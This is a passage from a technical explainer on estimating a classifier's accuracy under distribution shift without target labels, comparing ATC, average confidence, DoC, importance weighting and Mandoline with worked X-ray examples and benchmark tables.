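Zang and colleagues say the threshold makes the estimate less sensitive to numerical bias in the confidences, but note that ATC can still be badly biased if the shift changes how the scores relate to errors. The identity implies that a change in confidence affects ATC only if it moves a score across the threshold. If overconfidence raises a wrong prediction from 0.80 to 0.95, AC rises but ATC does not, since the score was already above the threshold. If it raises a wrong prediction from 0.74 to 0.76, AC hardly changes, but the score crosses the threshold and ATC wrongly counts the prediction as correct.

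### The guarantee on source data

The balance on the source is exact only for the labelled sample that set the threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that it also holds approximately for new data from the source distribution. With n labelled examples, the share of the source distribution below the threshold differs from the model's true source error by at most

2 √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ.

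The bound combines two sampling errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its true value, covers the measured error rate. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers the share of scores below t. It holds for all thresholds at once, which is necessary because t is chosen using the data. Each deviation is at most √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Since the threshold makes the two sample quantities equal, the true quantities differ by at most twice that amount with probability at least 1 − δ.

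For 95% certainty, the worst-case bound is 9.4 percentage points with 1,000 labelled images, 4.2 with 5,000 and 1.3 with 50,000. If false corrects and false incorrects each make up 4% of the predictions, the standard error from 5,000 images is only about 0.4 points.

The guarantee holds even if the score is uninformative. Suppose each X-ray's score were a random number between 0 and 1. If the model's error rate at hospital A were 20%, the threshold would be about 0.2, and about 80% of new images from hospital A would score above it, matching the model's accuracy. But about 80% of images from hospital B would also score above it, so ATC would just repeat the source accuracy, whatever the model's accuracy at hospital B. Passing a test on fresh source data therefore shows that the threshold is set correctly, but is no evidence that the estimate will be accurate at hospital B.

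### How the balance changes on the target

ATC's estimate is usually wrong even when the scores keep their meaning, so that the model is as likely to be right about an image above the threshold at hospital B as at hospital A.

At hospital A, the model is right on seven of the eight images above the threshold (87.5%) and on one of the two below it (50%). At hospital B, 60% of images are above the threshold and 40% below. If the same success rates held there, the true accuracy would be

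0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%.

ATC estimates 60%, which is 12.5 points too low. The reason is that ATC treats each image that moves below the threshold as the loss of a whole correct prediction. With these success rates, the expected loss is only 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375 of one. More generally, if the success rates above and below the threshold are a and b and neither changes, then

change in accuracy = (a − b) × change in the share above the threshold,

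while ATC reports the change in the share itself. It exaggerates the change unless the score separates right from wrong predictions perfectly, in which case a is 1 and b is 0. The exaggeration works in both directions. If 90% of images at hospital B were above the threshold, ATC would estimate 90% accuracy, but the true figure would be about 84%.

Zang and colleagues write that AC and ATC require covariate shift, but covariate shift alone does not make ATC accurate. In the calculation above, every kind of image can keep its success rate while the mix of images changes, which is consistent with covariate shift, yet ATC's estimate is off by 12.5 points.

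ATC can get the right answer when both the scores and the success rates fall. In the case with four mistakes, the model is right on five of the six images above the threshold (83%) and on one of the four below it (25%). Both rates are lower than at hospital A, which exactly offsets ATC's tendency to overestimate error. This pattern is plausible for real shifts, because Ovadia and colleagues found that models became more overconfident as images became more corrupted. It may be much of the reason ATC works in practice, though nothing in the algorithm makes the two effects the same size. A year after the method appeared, Maaz and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear why it works so well.

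A change in the class mix can upset the balance even if the images within each class stay the same. In the earlier chest-clinic example, the model is right on 97% of healthy patients and 60% of pneumonia patients. Suppose the rates are as follows.

| | Healthy | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| False corrects | 2% | 30% |
| False incorrects | 5% | 3% |
| Difference | −3 points | +27 points |

At hospital A, where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the differences cancel: 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 27 = 0. At a clinic where half the patients have it, they add up to +12 points, so ATC estimates 90.5% when the true accuracy is 78.5%. DoC's estimate for the same clinic was nearly 11 points too high, so thresholding does not reduce the error here. Li and colleagues treat the threshold as a calibration parameter, like the temperature or DoC's constant correction, and fit a separate threshold for each class.

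### Only the ranking of the scores counts

If we square every confidence, the threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.5625. The same two images from hospital A are below it and the same six from hospital B are above it, so ATC's estimate is still 60%. AC's estimate falls from 78.5% to 64.0%, and DoC's falls from 72.8% to 69.1%.

Maaz and colleagues prove the general result. If two scores put all possible predictions in the same order, ATC gives the same estimate with either of them. Their proof relies on their rule that the threshold must be one of the source scores. The same source image then marks the threshold under both scores, and the same target images lie below it. (With a midpoint rule, a target image lying between two source scores could still change sides, which again matters only for tiny samples.)

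This makes ATC unaffected by some kinds of miscalibration. A model that reports 0.99 whenever it should report 0.9, and 0.9 whenever it should report 0.7, is overconfident but can still rank its images correctly. AC would be wrong for such a model even without any shift. However, the order must hold between hospitals as well as within each one. If new scanners raise every confidence at B but not at A, the order within B is unchanged, but more of B's images rank above A's threshold image, so ATC's accuracy estimate rises.

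With two classes, the choice of score makes no difference. The two probabilities are c and 1 − c, so the confidence c determines both. Maaz and colleagues show that negative entropy and four other common measures of certainty all increase with c between 0.5 and 1. These five measures therefore rank the images in the same order as confidence does and give the same estimate.

With three or more classes, maximum confidence and negative entropy can rank images in opposite orders. For example, if a model assigns one X-ray probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 and another 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the second has the higher maximum confidence. But the second also has the higher entropy, 1.18 against 0.69, so negative entropy ranks the first as more certain. A threshold on maximum confidence can therefore count only the second image as correct, while a threshold on negative entropy can count only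 the first.

Maaz and colleagues measured how much this matters on three text datasets: tweets labelled with 6 emotions, tweets labelled with 20 emojis, and banking queries labelled with 77 intents. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on the first two classes of each dataset, then the first three, and so on up to the full set. For each classifier, they set the threshold on 1,000 random resamples of the validation data and averaged the errors. On the full six-emotion task, ATC was off by 1.33 percentage points with maximum confidence and 1.26 with negative entropy, while DoC was off by 2.97. Of the 75 banking classifiers with three or more classes, ATC with maximum confidence had the lowest error on 39 and DoC on 8. The scores generally differed by only tenths of a point, so they recommend maximum confidence, which is the fastest to compute.

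Those tests provide little evidence about shifted data, because the test examples came from the datasets' own test splits. Without a shift, the source guarantee already ensures that ATC does well with any score. The comparison with DoC is also weak, because DoC's regression was fitted to validation data from the same source, which has no real drop in accuracy to fit.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can affect ATC only if it changes the order of the images.

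With two classes, changing the temperature does not change ATC's estimate. If Δ is the difference between the two logits and T is the temperature, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)). This rises with Δ at every temperature, so the order of the images by confidence stays the same.

With more classes, the confidence at temperature T is

1 / (1 + Σ r_j^(1/T)), where r_j = e^(logit of class j − highest logit)

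and the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. Raising the temperature increases every r_j^(1/T), but it has the most effect on classes that were far behind. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a study of models that may decline to answer when unsure, gives an example with three classes.

| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
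| Input 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Input 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

For input 1, one class is clearly the most probable and the other two are tied. For input 2, the top two classes are close and the third has a probability near zero. At T = 1, the model is less confident on input 2 because the top two classes are so close. At T = 3, the order reverses because confidence falls more on input 1, where both of the less probable classes gain probability. If ATC's threshold started between the two inputs, temperature scaling could move each to the opposite side.

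The order can change more than once as the temperature changes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns networks that stop computing early when they are confident enough, has a four-class example with three images, A, B and C. From most to least confident, their order is B, A, C at a temperature of 0.3; A, B, C at 1; and A, C, B at 3.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Two inputs change places when their confidences cross on the way to the chosen temperature. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* concludes that scaling can help only for a vanishingly small set of inputs, but its condition covers only inputs whose confidences are exactly tied at that temperature. There may be many more pairs that crossed before reaching it. Tests by Garg and colleagues on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, showed a clear effect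 on ATC.

### The benchmark by Garg and colleagues

Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, the four BREEDS tasks and several WILDS datasets. The shifts included synthetic corruptions, newly collected versions of the same datasets, and new subpopulations. They trained classifiers on each source dataset and reported results with and without temperature scaling.

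Besides AC and DoC, their baselines included a method that trains two models separately and estimates the error rate as how often they disagree. This method requires twice as much training as the others. Temperature scaling does not affect it, because the method uses only the predicted classes.

The table gives estimation errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. ATC uses negative entropy and DoC has no fitted line. Living-17 is the BREEDS task with 17 classes of living things.

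| Target data | AC | DoC | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the lowest error in all three rows. On ImageNet's natural shifts, its error was about a seventh of DoC's, a much larger improvement than the two- to fourfold one that Garg and colleagues claim overall. On CIFAR-10's corruptions, its error was lower than the disagreement method's by a factor of 1.7.

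ATC was less clearly successful on Living-17. It removed more than half of AC's error, but its estimates were still off by 11 points on average. Estimates that far off would not be much use to a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model. New subpopulations are difficult because a model can be just as confident about an unfamiliar subtype as about a familiar one.

Temperature scaling did not always help ATC. On ImageNet's corruptions, it raised the error of ATC with entropy from 2.6 to 4.9 points, still below DoC's 7.9. The temperature that best fits the source labels need not balance false corrects and false incorrects on corrupted images, so the way scaling reorders the images can make the estimate worse. Scaling is close to essential for AC, but its effect on ATC needs to be tested.

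Garg and colleagues tested DoC with a line fitted on familiar subtypes. It beat ATC on one of the four BREEDS tasks, Nonliving-26 (26 classes of objects), with an error of 18.1 points against ATC's 19.4. Both errors are large, and the difference between them is small by comparison. ATC had the lower error on the other three tasks, without using any labelled shifts. ATC used maximum confidence as its score in this comparison, so these errors are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

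### A rerun in 2026

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* retests the same estimators on largely the same datasets with new models. It introduces a competing method, so its authors had no stake in ATC doing well. They trained each model with three random seeds and evaluated it at several stages of training. The table gives estimation errors in percentage points for some of the 18 groups of target data and the average over all 18.

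| Target data | AC | DoC | Disagreement | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.1 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 14.2 | 14.2 | 8.6 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 21.3 | 21.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 25.1 | 10.3 | 13.8 |
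| Average of all 18 groups | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions of ATC beat AC, DoC and disagreement on all 13 groups that used ImageNet photos or satellite images, including the BREEDS tasks. This supports the original findings for those datasets. On the five groups from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, at least one of the older methods beat both versions of ATC.

The CIFAR-10 result conflicts with the original benchmark. Garg and colleagues measured an error of 3.9 points for ATC with entropy on the corruptions, but in the rerun the error was 14.2, no better than AC's. The rerun's paper does not explain the difference, though its models came from several stages of training and included another type of network, ResNet18, which may account for some of it. Either way, ATC's advantage on a dataset can depend on how the model was trained.

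The MNIST row fits the earlier arithmetic. AC was off by only 2 points, so mean confidence stayed close to accuracy on the shifted digits. ATC is likely to exaggerate a fall in accuracy in this situation, because overconfidence does not grow enough to offset its downward bias. The paper reports only the size of the errors, not their direction, so we can't be certain that ATC's estimates were too low. But AC is the better choice when there is reason to think a model will stay calibrated.

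In the rerun, the choice of score also mattered more under shift than it did in the text experiments of Maaz and colleagues. Entropy was 1 point better than maximum confidence on ImageNet's natural shifts, but 1.5 points worse on its corruptions and 3.5 points worse on MNIST. Over all 18 groups the two were almost equal, so neither is a safe default. Computing both takes almost no extra computation, and a large difference between the two estimates means that at least one of them is wrong.

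## Why no estimator works for every kind of shift

In the 2026 rerun, ATC beat the older estimators on ImageNet but lost to at least one of them on handwritten digits. A better method might beat the older ones on both, but Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator that works from labelled source data and unlabelled target data can be right for every kind of shift.

### The impossibility result

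Suppose hospital A has unlimited labelled X-rays and hospital B has unlimited unlabelled ones. The practitioner then knows how often each kind of image occurs at both hospitals and how likely each label is for a given image at A, but not how likely each label is for a given image at B, written p_t(y|x). Garg and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that what the practitioner knows determines the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if it leaves just one possibility for p_t(y|x).

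One direction is easy to prove. If only one p_t(y|x) is possible, it determines the probability that the model misclassifies each image, and averaging these probabilities over B's images gives the error.

For the other direction, suppose two candidates, P and Q, both fit everything the practitioner knows but disagree about some images. A classifier could then predict "healthy" where P makes pneumonia more likely than Q does, and "pneumonia" where P makes it less likely. This classifier is more likely to be wrong on every disputed image if P is true than if Q is, so its error is higher under P. The available data are the same in both cases, so an estimator gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one.

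The proposition is about all classifiers together, so the differences between P and Q may still happen to cancel for one particular model. A hospital has no general reason to expect that of its own model.

More unlabelled X-rays would give a more precise estimate of the target input distribution, but they would not show which of the compatible labellings is the true one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for models that output a set of possible labels.

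*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that estimating accuracy, counting classes and calibrating are equivalent, in the sense that a perfect solution to any of them would solve the other two. With two classes, for example, a perfect accuracy estimator would also reveal how common each class is. Suppose the model labels 300 images "pneumonia" and 700 "healthy", and the estimator correctly reports accuracies of 80% and 90% for the two groups. Then 240 patients in the first group and 70 in the second have pneumonia, or 310 in total. Repeating this calculation for the images at each confidence level would give the true frequency of pneumonia at that level, which is enough to calibrate the model at B.

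### Importance weighting

Assuming covariate shift or label shift can remove the ambiguity. Importance weighting then gives the target error from the labelled source examples, by counting each mistake more heavily if examples of its kind are more common on the target. Under covariate shift,

error_T = average over source examples of [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] × 1(wrong),

and under label shift,

error_T = average over source examples of [p_t(y) / p_s(y)] × 1(wrong),

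where 1(wrong) is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction.

The first formula works only if every kind of target input also occurs on the source. The second needs the class frequencies on the target, which nobody has labelled. But label shift leaves the model's behaviour within each class unchanged, so one can work backwards from its predictions. If the model predicts pneumonia for a share r of the target images, then

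p_t(pneumonia) = (r − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate),

with both rates measured on the source. (The true positive rate is the share of pneumonia patients the model catches, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags.)

### The same confidences with two different errors

At a hypothetical source clinic, half the patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears in 90% of the pneumonia cases and 30% of the healthy patients, and the model predicts pneumonia whenever it finds one. This gives the following results at the source clinic.

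| | Share of images | Share with pneumonia | Confidence if calibrated | Mistakes, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 60% | 75% | 0.75 | 15% |
| No shadow | 40% | 12.5% | 0.875 | 5% |

The error at the clinic is 20%. At a second hospital, 42% of the images have a shadow.

Under covariate shift, a shadow still means a 75% chance of pneumonia. The weights are 0.42/0.60 = 0.7 for images with a shadow and 0.58/0.40 = 1.45 for the rest, so the error is

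0.7 × 15% + 1.45 × 5% = 17.75%.

Under label shift, the share of patients with pneumonia must be (0.42 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 20%. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for pneumonia patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for healthy ones. The 5% of mistakes without a shadow are missed pneumonia cases and the 15% with a shadow are healthy patients, so the error is

0.4 × 5% + 1.6 × 15% = 26%.

The confidences are identical in the two cases, with 42% of them at 0.75 and 58% at 0.875, so any method based on confidence alone must be wrong in at least one. AC estimates an error of 17.75%, and DoC gives the same estimate because the source gap is zero. This estimate is exact under covariate shift but 8.25 points too low under label shift. ATC can't place its threshold exactly because there are only two different scores. If it breaks ties at random, so that a third of the images at 0.75 fall below the threshold,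 it matches the source error of 20% but estimates 14% at the second hospital, too low under both shifts.

This example depends on the lopsided rates. If shadows appeared in 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients, the model would be wrong 10% of the time for each class and each kind of image, so its error would stay at 10% under either shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell-shaped classes and state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but the last step of their derivation has a sign mistake. With the sign corrected, the two errors are equal for some classifiers, such as one that splits two equally common classes at the midpoint. The impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

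Knowing the direction of causation can help us choose between the assumptions. Moreo notes that label shift suits problems where the model infers a cause from its effects, and covariate shift suits those where it predicts an effect from its causes. Pneumonia causes the shadow, so label shift's answer of 26% is more plausible here. This argument relies on medical knowledge, and we can't confirm it from the unlabelled images, but we can sometimes use them to rule out label shift. If only 20% of the images had a shadow, no mix of the two classes could explain it, because even among healthy patients 30% have one. If neither assumption holds, the 42% figure is compatible with any error from 0 to 100%.

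### Mandoline

With two kinds of image, computing the weights takes two divisions, one for each kind. Real X-rays never repeat exactly, so one has to estimate the ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x), commonly by training a second classifier to tell source images from target images. If this classifier gives a source image a probability q of coming from the target, the image's weight is q/(1 − q), adjusted for the sizes of the two samples.

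*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with importance weighting. When the inputs have many dimensions, the estimated ratios are unreliable and a few examples can get most of the weight. The method also fails when source and target inputs barely overlap, even if they differ only in something irrelevant. Suppose the source images come from hospital A and the target images come from hospital B, whose scanners print a serial number in the corner of every image. No image from A has that number, so they all get a weight of zero, and the estimated error is zero however bad the model is.

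In their system, Mandoline, the user specifies which differences matter by writing short "slicing functions" that sort examples into groups, such as reviews containing the word "not". Mandoline then weights examples by group instead of by the raw input. Suppose a model is 70% accurate on images from portable scanners and 95% accurate on the rest. At hospital A, 20% of images come from portable scanners, so accuracy is 90%. At hospital B, the share is 60%, so the estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 95% = 80%. The serial number no longer affects the estimate because no slicing function uses it.

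This estimate is exact if accuracy within each group stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove that weighting on the relevant properties that shift is enough, as long as p(y|x) doesn't change and every group in the target also appears in the source. If the user overlooks a relevant difference, the estimate is biased. Slicing functions can also be noisy, so Mandoline lets users state how reliable they think each one is and corrects the weights accordingly.

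In the Mandoline paper's tests on images and text, the method's estimation error was as little as a third of standard importance weighting's when the slices captured the shift completely. When the slices were noisy and missed part of a large shift, the error was still as little as half that of the baselines. The method is therefore most useful when the user knows what has changed. It has a real advantage over ATC at a hospital with good records of its scanners and patients, but doesn't help much without such records.

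Garg and colleagues compared ATC with a version of Mandoline that groups images only by the model's confidence. After temperature scaling, this version's estimation error on ImageNet's natural shifts was 6.5 points, compared with 0.8 for ATC with entropy. It assumes that predictions at a given confidence are right as often on the target as on the source, and its large error suggests that this assumption failed. The result is weak evidence of how Mandoline would perform with well-chosen slices.

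Importance weighting does better on data with few features. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, tested estimators on prediction tasks using US census records, such as predicting a person's income bracket. They trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016 and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. To make errors comparable across tasks, they divided each error by the standard error of the model's accuracy on a sample of 2,000. On this scale, chance variation between batches would by itself give an error of about 0.8.

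| Estimator | Mean error in accuracy, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 |
| ATC | 1.58 |
| DoC, with a fitted line | 1.13 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| PAPE | 0.97 |

PAPE uses importance weights to recalibrate the model's confidences for the target and then averages them. In the paper that introduced PAPE, ATC hardly improved on assuming no change at all, a very different result from the one on ImageNet.

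### When ATC's threshold stays valid

To find out when ATC works, Garg and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two classes and two features, one reliable and one spurious. The reliable feature varies in size but is always positive for one class and negative for the other. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and only tends to match the class. For X-rays, the reliable feature might be the lung shadow, and the spurious one a mark left by a portable scanner that hospital A uses mostly for its sickest patients. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The further the total is from zero, the higher the classifier's confidence.

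Let the weights be 1 for the reliable feature and 0.5 for the spurious one, and let the strength of the reliable feature be uniform between 0.1 and 1.1. For a patient from the positive class (the negative class is a mirror image), the total lies between 0.6 and 1.6 if the spurious feature agrees with the class, so the prediction is always right. If the spurious feature points to the wrong class, the total lies between −0.4 and 0.6, and the prediction is wrong whenever the reliable feature is weaker than 0.5, which happens in 40% of these cases.

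ATC sets its threshold so that the number of source examples below it equals the number of mistakes. Here that threshold is a distance of 0.2 from zero, or a confidence of 0.55. The examples below it are the misled ones with a reliable feature between 0.3 and 0.7, which are also 40% of the misled group. No other examples are that close to zero.

In both groups, then, the share of examples below the threshold equals the share of mistakes, which is 40% where the spurious feature is misleading and zero elsewhere. If the feature is misleading more often at hospital B, only the sizes of the groups change, so true and estimated error rise together. Even if it is misleading for every target example, both are 40%. Garg and colleagues use this idea in their Theorem 1 to prove that, for any linear classifier with a positive weight on the reliable feature, ATC with maximum confidence converges to the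 true accuracy however the spurious correlation changes.

The theorem also shows which source data matter. In this example, the classifier makes mistakes only when the spurious feature misleads it, so only those cases help to place the threshold. If the feature misleads in 1% of source cases, 5,000 labelled images include about 50 useful ones.

Now suppose the reliable feature is weaker on the target, uniform between 0.1 and 0.6, and again take only misled examples. The model is still wrong below 0.5, so its true error is 80%. But only the 60% of examples between 0.3 and 0.6 fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error of 60%. It counts the 40% between 0.1 and 0.3 as right when they are wrong, and this is only partly offset by the 20% between 0.5 and 0.6, which it counts as wrong when they are right.

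The table compares the estimators, assuming 20% of the source examples are misled. The AC and DoC columns come from converting each total z into a confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), and averaging the confidences.

| Data | True accuracy | ATC | DoC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 20% misled | 92% | 92% | 92% | 71% |
| 50% misled | 80% | 80% | 87% | 66% |
| All misled | 60% | 60% | 77% | 56% |
| All misled, reliable feature weaker | 20% | 40% | 75% | 54% |

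Even where ATC fails, its estimate is closer than the other two. The failure here occurs under ordinary covariate shift, because the sign of the reliable feature gives the class both before and after the shift, so p(y|x) has not changed. Every target example also has counterparts in the source data, so importance weighting on the two features would give the correct error of 80%.

Garg and colleagues intended the model as a starting point for theory, not as a description of real images. In it, ATC's estimates can stay accurate when a misleading cue appears more or less often, but can fail if the useful evidence becomes weaker. Both could easily happen at once when a hospital changes its scanners.

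### What recent estimators assume

Recent papers tend to state their assumptions. Białek and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) write that estimation is impossible without assumptions, and they assume covariate shift. They warn that their method, PAPE, fails if p(y|x) changes and cannot calibrate predictions for kinds of input absent from the source data. PAPE works best with few features, because it needs more labelled data as their number grows.

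*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses a looser definition of covariate shift, which only requires the set of classes to stay the same. This condition is too weak to determine accuracy. In the shadow example, the two hospitals have the same two classes, but the error could still be 17.75% or 26%.

Moreo tests methods under covariate shift and label shift separately. One of them, LEAP, solves linear equations for how often the model gives each prediction for each true class, and those equations hold only under label shift. Moreo describes ATC and DoC as able to deal with both shifts, but they can't be exact under both. The user in effect tells DoC which shift to expect by choosing the data used to fit its line. For the label-shift tests, Moreo fitted the line on source samples with different class mixes. For the covariate-shift tests, Moreo had no labelled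 target examples to imitate the shift with, so he fitted the line on random source samples.

Other work allows inputs and classes to change together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that accuracy can be identified if only the class frequencies and a few features shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) tests a newer estimator on these "sparse" shifts and on natural ones. With a linear model and a sparse covariate shift, this estimator was more accurate than the 2022 method at every size of performance change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader family that includes both covariate and label shift, because critics have found either assumption alone too narrow for common tasks. A broader assumption is more likely to hold, but it allows more possibilities for p_t(y|x), which makes accuracy harder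 to determine.

The best estimator can also vary within one family of shift. In Kivimäki and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, all with covariate shift, AC often beat more complex estimators, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

### Faulty data in a changed population

All these assumptions concern changes in the world, such as different patients or a different share of sick people. But the data can also change because of a recording fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can look the same, using the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and entered zeros,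 although nobody's behaviour has changed.

They simulated each cause alone and then both together, and compared two estimators. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport matches each new record to a labelled old one and copies its label, which treats the shift as a change in how the data were recorded. The table gives each estimator's error, in points out of 100, in estimating the model's F1 score. F1 combines the share of actual leavers the model catches with the share of the leavers it predicts who do leave.

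| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Recording (zeros for half the users) | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption matched the cause of the shift. Importance weighting failed on the recording fault because it gave extra weight to old users with zero activity, who were likely to leave, while many of the new zeros came from active listeners. When both changes occurred together, both methods did worse than assuming no change. Assuming no change may have done better only because the two changes happened to partly cancel in their effect on the score.

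Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in the labelled source data. If the system's logs show that 50% of lookups failed, one can blank out the same fields in 50% of the source records and run the model on them. Importance weighting then corrects for the change in population, using only features that the fault did not affect. They tested this on real datasets with simulated faults. The table gives the errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for the missing-data faults.

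| Estimator | Twelve tabular tasks | Subscribers leaving | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the fault and reweight | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combination had the lowest error on all three, though on loan defaults the gain over optimal transport was tiny. These tests assumed that engineers had identified every fault. In a separate test with four faults at once, the errors grew as more of the faults went unidentified.

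A hospital could do something similar if it knew, for example, that some of B's images had arrived at a lower resolution. It could reduce the resolution of the same share of A's images, measure the accuracy on them and reweight for the difference in patients. But this still fails if the population changes in a way that the usable features don't capture. In a twelve-week trial on the streaming data, the combined method missed a sharp fall in the F1 score in week 8. The score fell even without the simulated faults, and the share of subscribers leaving that week was nearly double that of the week before.

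## Shifts where accuracy falls and confidence stays high

Suppose the pneumonia cases in hospital A's training images were all bacterial, and hospital B also treats viral pneumonia. The correct label is still "pneumonia" and B's images are just as sharp, but some show patterns the model never learned. The model may make many more mistakes on those images with about the same confidence as before. AC and DoC would then miss most of the drop in accuracy, because they estimate accuracy from average confidence.

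### Confidence that is too high and confidence in the wrong order

Suppose the model classifies ten X-rays at hospital B, with confidences

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84,

and gets six of them right. Mean confidence is 0.927, so AC estimates 93% accuracy when the truth is 60%.

If the four mistakes are the four least confident predictions, confidence is too high but still ranks the images correctly. If the mistakes are at 0.99, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.86, the ranking is useless as well. Researchers measure the ranking by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 1 in the first case, which is a perfect score, and 0.46 in the second, where a random ranking would score 0.5. It is 0.46 because the right prediction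 has the higher confidence in only 11 of the 24 possible pairs.

Excess confidence makes AC overestimate accuracy, and it makes DoC do the same if the excess is larger at B than at A. A bad ranking affects ATC less directly. As long as mistakes tend to get the lowest scores, a shift that causes more mistakes also tends to push more scores below the threshold. If the ranking no longer places mistakes near the bottom, new mistakes can score above the threshold, and ATC counts them as correct.

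Rescaling can lower confidence that is too high, but it can't correct the ranking of images by confidence. Any increasing function of confidence leaves all 24 pairs in the same order. Temperature scaling can reorder some images when there are three or more classes, but adjusting its single parameter can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### New subtypes of known classes

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured both problems under subpopulation shift. They trained image classifiers to recognise broad classes from only some subtypes of each class, then tested them on new images of those subtypes and of subtypes absent from training. Every test image belonged to one of the classes used in training.

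The experiments used five architectures, all trained from random weights: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 (a Vision Transformer) and ConvNeXt-T. Only AlexNet and ResNet-18 were used on CIFAR-100, whose images are very small. ImageNet-25 groups ImageNet photos into 25 broad classes, such as dogs and fungi, and takes its unseen subtypes from a larger version of ImageNet. iNaturalist contains wildlife photos, with 25 biological orders as classes and species as subtypes.

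The table gives the ranges of accuracy and confidence across the architectures, in percentage points. The AUROC figures are for ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, where they are for ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Subtypes seen / unseen | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence | AUROC, seen to unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60 / 40 | 35–40 | 7–12 | 0.89 to 0.73 |
| ImageNet-25 | 383 / 3,872 | 29–34 | 9–11 | 0.93 to 0.78 |
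| Living-17 (BREEDS) | 34 / 34 | 29–37 | 7–10 | 0.93 to 0.75 |
| Nonliving-26 (BREEDS) | 52 / 52 | 33–39 | 8–16 | 0.92 to 0.76 |
| iNaturalist | 3,427 / 3,427 | 7–13 | 2–4 | 0.90 to 0.85 |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy for every model on every dataset. The ranking also got worse, and AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on every dataset except iNaturalist, where it fell by 0.05. The figures come from single training runs, but the calibration gaps were similar when Su and colleagues retrained with a second random seed.

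On the three datasets built from ImageNet, calibration error rose more for the newer architectures, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, than for either ResNet. Minderer and colleagues had found that some newer architectures, including the Vision Transformer, stayed better calibrated under shift, so architecture alone may not explain the advantage they saw.

Such shifts would also affect a hospital that lets its model decline uncertain cases. Su and colleagues calculated the error rate when a model answers only its most confident fraction of images, averaged over all possible fractions. On Living-17, this average rose from 1.4% for seen subtypes to 24.8% for unseen ones.

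### Corruption at the same loss of accuracy

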